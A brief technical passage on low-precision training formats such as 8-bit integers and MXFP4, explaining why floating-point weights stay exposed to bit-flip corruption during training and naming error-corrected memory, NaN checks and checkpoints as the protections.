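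Networks are sometimes trained in short formats. *Training High-Performance and Large-Scale Deep Neural Networks with Full 8-bit Integers* describes training done entirely in 8-bit integers. Some recent language models finish their training in a short format. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, had its expert weights in MXFP4, a microscaling format with 4-bit floating-point elements, during its final training stage.

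Integer formats therefore offer little protection during most large training runs, even if the finished model will run in INT8 or INT4. The weights stay in floating point, so flipped exponent bits remain a danger, and a corrupted value can spread into later updates instead of affecting a single answer. Protection has to come from error-corrected memory, checks for NaN and saved copies of the model.
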